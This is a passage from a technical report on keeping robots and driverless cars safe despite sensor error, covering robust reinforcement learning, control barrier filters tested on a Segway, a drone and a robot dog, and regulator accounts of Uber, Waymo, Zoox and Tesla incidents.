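No method was best on all three robots. Adding SA to Radial or WocaR-RL helped every time, but SA alone kept only 7 per cent of its reward on Walker2d. On Hopper, even the best method earned less than half of what the SA policy earns without an attack. Requiring more robustness could also lower the reward under attack. When Andam and colleagues reduced the reward loss allowed in RaC-Radial from 20 to 10 per cent, its reward on HalfCheetah under one type of attack fell from 4,680 to 888. Each row reports the best policy from a search over training settings, so a designer who trains once should expect a lower reward.

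The number of adversaries matters because an adversary's strength depends on how it was trained. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou's *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows that the settings that produce the strongest adversary against one policy often produce a weak one against another. Earlier studies typically tried 30 to 200 adversaries, so some of their policies may have looked robust only because the studies missed a stronger attack. Attack experiments can reveal weaknesses but cannot rule them out, whereas the certified actions in Pong hold against every attack within the noise bound.

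Most of these tests also use the same noise bound for every variable in the sensor reading, although a real robot may measure its speed much more accurately than its position. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) tests ordinary PPO and three robust versions with bounds that differ between variables.

### A margin learned from the reward

Training can also produce a safety margin directly. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal behind two pillars that it could not sense. The policy received only the position and velocity of the arm's tip and the position of the goal. The pillars had the same nominal positions in every run, so the policy could learn where they were from the reward. The policy could not observe their radius or their random drift of up to 15 mm.

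If the reward penalises only collisions, a path that misses a pillar by 1 mm scores as well as one that misses by 50 mm, and shorter paths score better. The learned path therefore skims the surface. Hao added a penalty that starts 80 mm from the pillar and grows towards it:

1.5 × ((80 − d) / 80)²

where d is the distance to the surface in millimetres. At 10 mm this costs about 1.15 points per step, and at 48 mm only 0.24. The arm trained at a pillar radius of 30 mm and then faced larger pillars. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision.

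| Reward | Trained policies | Clearance at 30 mm | Safe at 30 mm | Safe at 40 mm | Safe at 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 50 times larger | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| With proximity penalty | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Two other versions without the proximity penalty also kept only 8 to 10 mm of clearance. All 30 policies trained with the penalty still succeeded in at least half of their runs with the largest pillars, compared with one of the 30 trained without it. The wider path was 19 per cent longer.

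The main unknown in this experiment is the size of the obstacle, not sensor noise, since the arm's position is known exactly. A pillar whose radius is 20 mm larger than expected does reduce clearance as much as a steady position error of 20 mm towards it. But the experiment could not have produced dithering, because the policy had no noisy readings to react to and took the same path to a given goal whatever the size of the pillars.

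The arm also passed about 78 mm from the pillar's centre whatever the pillar's size. A radius of 55 mm therefore left 23 mm of clearance on average, and 5.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. A conventional planner that sensed the pillars adjusted to their size and never collided, although its paths were more than twice as long. Sensing the pillars did not help the policies trained without the proximity penalty, which still collided in 83 per cent of runs with 55 mm pillars.

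Hao lists a weakness in the simulation that probably exaggerates the difference. The arm lost only 0.2 points per step when passing through a pillar, so a policy without the proximity penalty gained little by going around. Raising that deduction helped only a few of the policies, but Hao tested just two larger values in full.

### A Segway that misjudges its distance

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports the first hardware test of the measurement-robust condition, which adds a margin based on the noise bound. A Segway drove forward at 1 m/s and had to stay behind a line 2 m from the origin. It estimated its position with a stereo camera, and the researchers treated the position from a motion-capture system or the wheel encoders as true. They used these measurements to set the noise bound at 0.4 m.

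A Segway has to start braking before it reaches the line, because to slow down it must first roll its wheels ahead of its body so that it leans back. The filter therefore simulates one second of a simple balancing controller at every step, and permits only actions after which that controller could still keep the Segway behind the line. Each condition the filter checks includes the margin for sensor error. The calculation ran 250 times a second on the Segway's own computer.

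In a simulation where the estimated position was always 0.4 m behind the true position, the Segway crossed the line after 3 seconds with an ordinary filter and stayed behind it with the robust one. The real Segway crossed after 6.7 seconds with the ordinary filter, while its estimated position was still on the safe side. The filter had worked correctly, but with an incorrect position estimate. The robust filter kept both the estimated and true positions on the safe side.

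The paper shows one hardware run of each filter, which is enough to confirm that the method works on a physical machine with a real camera but not to estimate how often it fails. As in the earlier simulations by Dean and colleagues, some of the constants used to compute the margin came from sampled slopes and could be too small. The test also involved no choice between left and right, because moving away from the line is safe wherever the Segway is.

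### Filters that commit to a side

Rober and colleagues tested added margins, common safe actions and learned caution on the same obstacle. Filters with an added margin let the vehicle collide when the margin is too small for the actual error. The barrier condition is again a·u + b ≥ 0, where a is the effect of the action u on h and b is the slack without any action. Filters that look for a common safe action make the vehicle hesitate when the uncertainty set includes states on both sides of the centre line, because the sideways part of a is positive for some of those states and negative for others.

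Their first new filter handles the two terms differently:

b_min + a(x̂)·u ≥ 0

Here b_min is the smallest slack of any state in the uncertainty set, and a(x̂) is the effect of the action at the estimated state. The filter therefore uses the worst case for the slack but not for the effect of the action. Rober and colleagues call it a drift-measurement-robust filter, where the drift is the part of the motion that the action does not control.

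For example, suppose a vehicle is 1 m short of the obstacle's centre and chooses its velocity directly, with forward speed v and leftward speed w. Its estimate is 0.05 m left of centre and ε is 0.3 m, so it could be anywhere from 0.25 m right to 0.35 m left. With h and α as in the earlier worked example of a common safe action, the new condition is

v ≤ 0.469 + 0.05w

The new filter favours leaving the centre line, because moving left at 1 m/s raises the permitted forward speed from 0.47 to 0.52 m/s. The stricter filter, which requires the action to be safe for every possible position, lowers the limit to 0.25 m/s for the same motion, because the vehicle might be on the right.

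However, the filter may steer the wrong way. If this vehicle is really 0.25 m to the right, moving left at 1 m/s and forward at 0.52 m/s breaks the true barrier condition. Rober and colleagues prove that, if the noise bound is correct, the filter can fail only through this kind of mismatch between a at the estimate and a at the true state.

The filter can therefore check an action after choosing it, by computing how much smaller a·u could be at another possible state than at the estimate. If the action satisfies the new condition with at least that much to spare, it is safe for every state in the uncertainty set. In the example, a·u could be smaller by 0.6, and an action that moves left at 1 m/s passes only if its forward speed is at most 0.22 m/s, slightly below the 0.25 m/s limit for a common safe action. Any action that passes the check is a common safe action, so the guarantee holds only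 when the filter acts as cautiously as the filters it is meant to improve on. The guarantee covers a whole run only if every action in it passes, and the paper does not report how often that happened.

The second filter, called neural measurement-robust, replaces the search for b_min with a small network. The network receives the estimate and the noise bound, and outputs how much to subtract from the slack at the estimate. It learns in two stages:

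1. It imitates the drift-robust filter. A program samples estimates and noise bounds, computes the correction that the first filter would make for each, and trains the network to reproduce it.
2. It practises on whole simulated runs, each with a random steady bias. The training objective penalises true positions that come too close to the obstacle, departures from the action that the original controller wanted, and large corrections.

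The first stage makes the network as cautious as its teacher. The second lets it act less cautiously wherever the vehicle has room to spare. This filter has no formal guarantee, because nothing prevents the network from acting with too little caution in a situation it was not trained on.

### Collisions, stalls and computing time

In the main test, the vehicle could accelerate at up to 1 m/s² in each direction, and its original controller drove straight at the goal. The test included 1,000 runs per filter at each of six bounds on the position error, from zero to 0.5 m. The velocity error, in m/s, could be up to half the position bound. A run ended when the vehicle collided, when it reached the goal, or after 20 seconds. The vehicle counted as having reached the goal when its estimated position did, so at the largest noise bound it could still have been half a metre away.

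The filters that search for a common safe action were slow and often timed out when there was any noise. The duality-based filter of Tan and colleagues got around the obstacle more often than GUARDIAN, but took a long time. GUARDIAN also collided, because its assumption of a common safe direction fails in front of an obstacle.

Among the filters with an added margin, the one by Nanayakkara and colleagues collided at the higher noise bounds when γ₁ and γ₂ were 0.2 and was slow when both were 1.0, especially when there was little noise. The version by Daş and colleagues, which tunes γ₁ and γ₂ while driving, had no collisions up to a noise bound of 0.2 m and was the fastest of the existing robust filters. It began to collide at 0.3 m, where its theory guarantees only that the vehicle stays within an enlarged set that can include part of the obstacle. The comparison left out the original measurement-robust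 condition of Dean and colleagues, which may have no valid solution when errors are large.

Neither new filter had a collision at any noise bound. The learned filter was as fast as the self-tuning filter at 0.1 and 0.2 m. For larger errors, it was at least as fast as the filter with γ₁ and γ₂ set to 1.0.

Rober and colleagues repeated the test on a simulated drone with 12 state variables that also had to stay within tilt and altitude limits. The table gives the results for 1,000 runs per filter and noise bound, and the computing time per control step for the vehicle and the drone. The drone test omitted GUARDIAN because its value function is impractical to compute for 12 variables.

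| Filter | Unsafe runs, ε = 0.1 | Unsafe runs, ε = 0.3 | Timeouts, ε = 0.1 / 0.3 | Average time to goal, ε = 0.3 | Computing time, vehicle / drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0 / 0 | 4.33 s | 0.01 / 0.01 ms |
| Ordinary barrier condition | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0 / 0 | 4.50 s | 0.26 / 0.47 ms |
| Added margin, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 0% | 15.5% | 0 / 0 | 4.51 s | 0.26 / 0.51 ms |
| Added margin, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1.0 | 0% | 3.8% | 0 / 0 | 4.54 s | 0.31 / 0.59 ms |
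| Added margin, self-tuning | 0% | 15.7% | 0 / 0 | 4.51 s | 0.30 / 0.54 ms |
| Common safe action, duality-based | 0% | 0% | 3.0% / 2.0% | 4.68 s | 2.73 / 45.28 ms |
| Drift-robust | 0% | 0% | 0 / 0 | 4.58 s | 0.61 / 2.27 ms |
| Learned | 0% | 0% | 0 / 0 | 4.56 s | 0.31 / 0.57 ms |

Choosing common safe actions worked better in the drone experiments than in the vehicle experiments. The duality-based filter had no unsafe runs, timed out in only 2 or 3 per cent of runs, and took about a tenth of a second longer to reach the goal than the learned filter. Its larger disadvantage was computing time of 45 ms per step, which limited it to about 22 actions a second, whereas the learned filter was almost as fast as an ordinary filter.

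Even if a controller has no collisions in 1,000 runs at each noise bound, its true collision rate at each bound could still be up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a robot that passes a hundred obstacles a day could hit one every three or four days.

That figure also applies only to the test conditions, which closely matched the learned filter's training, since both used steady biases drawn at random from the same kind of range. A steady bias is also an easy case for a filter that commits to the side its estimate suggests. Neither new filter has memory, so with fresh noise at each reading, a vehicle near the line could receive opposite corrections from one step to the next. The experiments do not show how often it would stall or crash.

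### Ten runs on a robot dog

Rober and colleagues also tested the learned filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot estimated its position from its own odometry, which underestimated the distance it had walked. The researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm, so the estimate was always too far to the right. The robot made ten runs with each filter, from evenly spaced starting positions.

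With an ordinary filter, three of the ten runs ended in a collision. When the robot started on the left, the sideways error could put its estimated position on the other side of the first obstacle, so the robot did not turn far enough. When it started on the right, the sideways error would have kept it clear of the second obstacle, but the robot had walked farther than it estimated and turned too late. With the learned filter, all ten runs were safe. The researchers had set this filter's noise bound to cover the added error and to grow with the odometry drift, so the test did not show what happens when the bound is wrong. The test also left out the other robust filters.

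Ten safe runs are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If they were a random sample, we could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is at most about 26 per cent. The difference between the filters could also be luck. If both were equally likely to fail and there were three collisions in twenty runs, all three would happen with the ordinary filter about one time in ten. The case for the learned filter on the robot therefore depends more on the recorded paths than on the number of collisions. In those paths, the ordinary filter's collisions follow directly from the errors that the learned filter allowed for.

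## What deployed driverless vehicles have shown

Outsiders learn about a controller's choices on public roads mainly from what regulators publish after something goes wrong. The most detailed such account concerns a test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in emergencies. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software classified her.

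| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
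| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal based on its label. It assumed that a vehicle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would not move. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions, which showed that Herzberg was moving sideways. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

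The car was travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph). Uber had limited its automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate of increase in braking to 5 m/s³, so at that speed the car needed about 42 m to stop. It was about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision and about 28 m away at 1.5 seconds. The last chance to stop therefore came roughly 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software was predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

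The software planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds it calculated that this would no longer work. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies, during which the system did not brake while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company feared that without the delay, false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

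Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only slightly, because braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would still have left the car at roughly 35 mph. Harder braking could have made a large difference. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

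The labels alternated, much as a vehicle's actions do when it dithers on its decision boundary, but the car kept driving because none of the predicted paths entered its lane until 1.5 seconds before impact. A controller that looked for an action safe under every one of these predictions would also have kept driving, because the predictions did not include the true path.

The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. It does not attribute the crash to sensor noise. Uber's system reported no sensor failure during the trip, and the published timeline gives the labels the software assigned but not how much higher it scored one than another.

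Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. The first change adds memory, as hysteresis does, but it keeps past evidence rather than the past choice. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

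### Slowing down where the car had to stop

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The car ended up in flowing water, and nobody had recovered it a day later, when KSAT published *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on faster roads.

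Slowing down is a sensible response to many kinds of uncertainty because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time. But it does not make deep water safe to enter. The barrier condition would require the permitted speed to fall to zero at the water's edge, whereas a fixed reduction in speed would still let the car drive in.

The car detected the water, and Waymo did not attribute the incident to sensor noise in its filing. The company left the form's field for the cause blank, so the filing does not show whether the software was nearly undecided between stopping and driving on, or clearly preferred to drive on slowly.

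Waymo's interim remedy kept the cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding but did not change that choice, while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. In May another Waymo still drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on* (2026). The company suspended service in six cities that month, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

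On 20 June 2026, an empty car operated by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote worker guided it back out. Zoox states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. It recalled and updated all 105 vehicles and found no injuries and no other event of this kind. Late detection would explain the hard braking, but Zoox left the report's cause field blank.

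In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo lists 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that gave too much priority to other hazards could enter a construction zone even if it had estimated its surroundings correctly.

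The July remedy made cars slow down when they detected that they "may be" in a construction zone, so that weaker evidence triggers caution. Waymo had returned to the freeways on 25 June, and its cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a secondary account of the next filing, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California then barred the cars from its freeways and that its Department of Motor Vehicles called them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

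Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed a new recall on 19 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events and had not finished a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. These accounts do not establish whether the July remedy failed or the cars mishandled the later closures for a new reason.

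### Cameras that cannot tell when they are blinded

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, so a person must supervise it. It relies on cameras, and a separate function is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded their view and warn the driver. In terms of safety margins, this function must detect when sensor noise exceeds the usual bound.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024 and closed it on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). On the same day, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, opening summary of the same title, 2026). NHTSA suspects that FSD fails to detect a degraded view and to warn the driver appropriately.

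Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the agency has so far identified nine incidents, including the death of a pedestrian. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. It had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's later update to the function would have affected only three of the nine incidents. The agency suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

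NHTSA has since sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, asking the company for more detail about its design and testing. After a crash in mid-October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis, which can end in a recall but is not a finding that the cars are defective.

### Stopped cars that set off too soon

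Several recalls concern cars that stopped correctly but then moved. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, the car obeyed a signal to stop, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, judged the junction clear and drove into a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Waymo finished updating its software for such junctions on 6 November.

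Zoox reported a related fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). In rare cases, a car about to move off could lose track of a person lying beside it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo issued an update, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations now under investigation happened after the update.

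In the first two cases, a person disappeared from the sensor data but was still there. A controller that stores the reason for stopping, and moves only on positive evidence that the reason has gone, would handle both cases better than one that uses only current sensor data. The filings describe the vehicles' behaviour, not their program design, so they do not prove that a lack of memory was the fault. A drawback of this rule is that a car will stay where it is if it never gets the evidence it needs to move.

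### When stopping is a safe default

On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco and several Waymo robotaxis stopped. One blocked traffic at the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets and another stood disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The mayor counted at least five stranded cars, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger sat in a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff moved the car to the right-hand lane. The news reports do not establish which cars stopped deliberately and which the water had disabled.

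A stalled vehicle on a street blocks other people, whereas the cautious filters that stalled in simulation only ran out of time. Robotaxis halted in the middle of San Francisco's streets during a power cut in December 2025, and Semafor reports that at least a hundred Baidu taxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026. In July, the top US vehicle safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

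Standing still is safe only if it keeps the car in the safe set. On an empty test track, a car approaching a fixed obstacle can stay safe by stopping, as long as it can stop in time. Stopping in rising water is unsafe, and stopping in a freeway lane may be, because the next driver may not expect a stationary car. A definition of safety that covers only the car and the obstacle also leaves out an ambulance blocked behind the car.

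A car that comes to a flooded lane should therefore stop before the water, preferably where other traffic can pass. It must decide early, because once it is in a junction, both driving on and staying may be bad. For the same reason, the vehicle in the running example should leave the centre line while the obstacle is still far away.

The earliest such decision is to keep the cars from setting out. On 18 November, Waymo followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, but cars were stuck before it fully suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. Before the next storm, it stopped service at 4 a.m. on 23 November. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." Suspending service prevents cars from blocking junctions but leaves passengers without rides, and someone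 still has to decide how bad a forecast must be to justify it.

### Crash rates and closeness to the boundary

Despite these failures, Waymo's driverless vehicles had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported in November. That many miles provide much stronger evidence about injuries than a handful of recalls. The stalls and closed-lane entries do not contradict this finding, because most of them injured nobody and so were not counted.

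The average applies to the roads and weather in which Waymo chose to drive, and the software changed over those miles. The average also combines how often a car comes close to a decision boundary with how often doing so causes an injury. Suppose one controller gets within its sensor error of a dangerous boundary every 10,000 miles, and one such approach in 1,000 causes an injury. Another gets that close only every 100,000 miles, but one approach in 100 causes an injury. Both would have 27 injury crashes in 270 million miles. But the first hesitates ten times as often, and a change in conditions that made each approach more dangerous could affect the two very differently.

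A single incident does not show how close the controller was to choosing differently. A car that drives into a flood may have scored "drive on" at 0.51 and "stop" at 0.49, or at 0.99 and 0.01. A margin or hysteresis could help in the first case, where slightly different readings might have stopped the car, but not in the second, where the controller strongly favored the wrong action. Near misses in which the car happened to choose well do not lead to a recall.

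To distinguish these cases, an investigator would need the scores the car gave the actions it rejected and the likely error in its estimate at that moment. The NTSB could trace the Uber car's labels to a tenth of a second because the company provided its logs. The recall filings for the flood, the smoke and the construction zones contain no such data.
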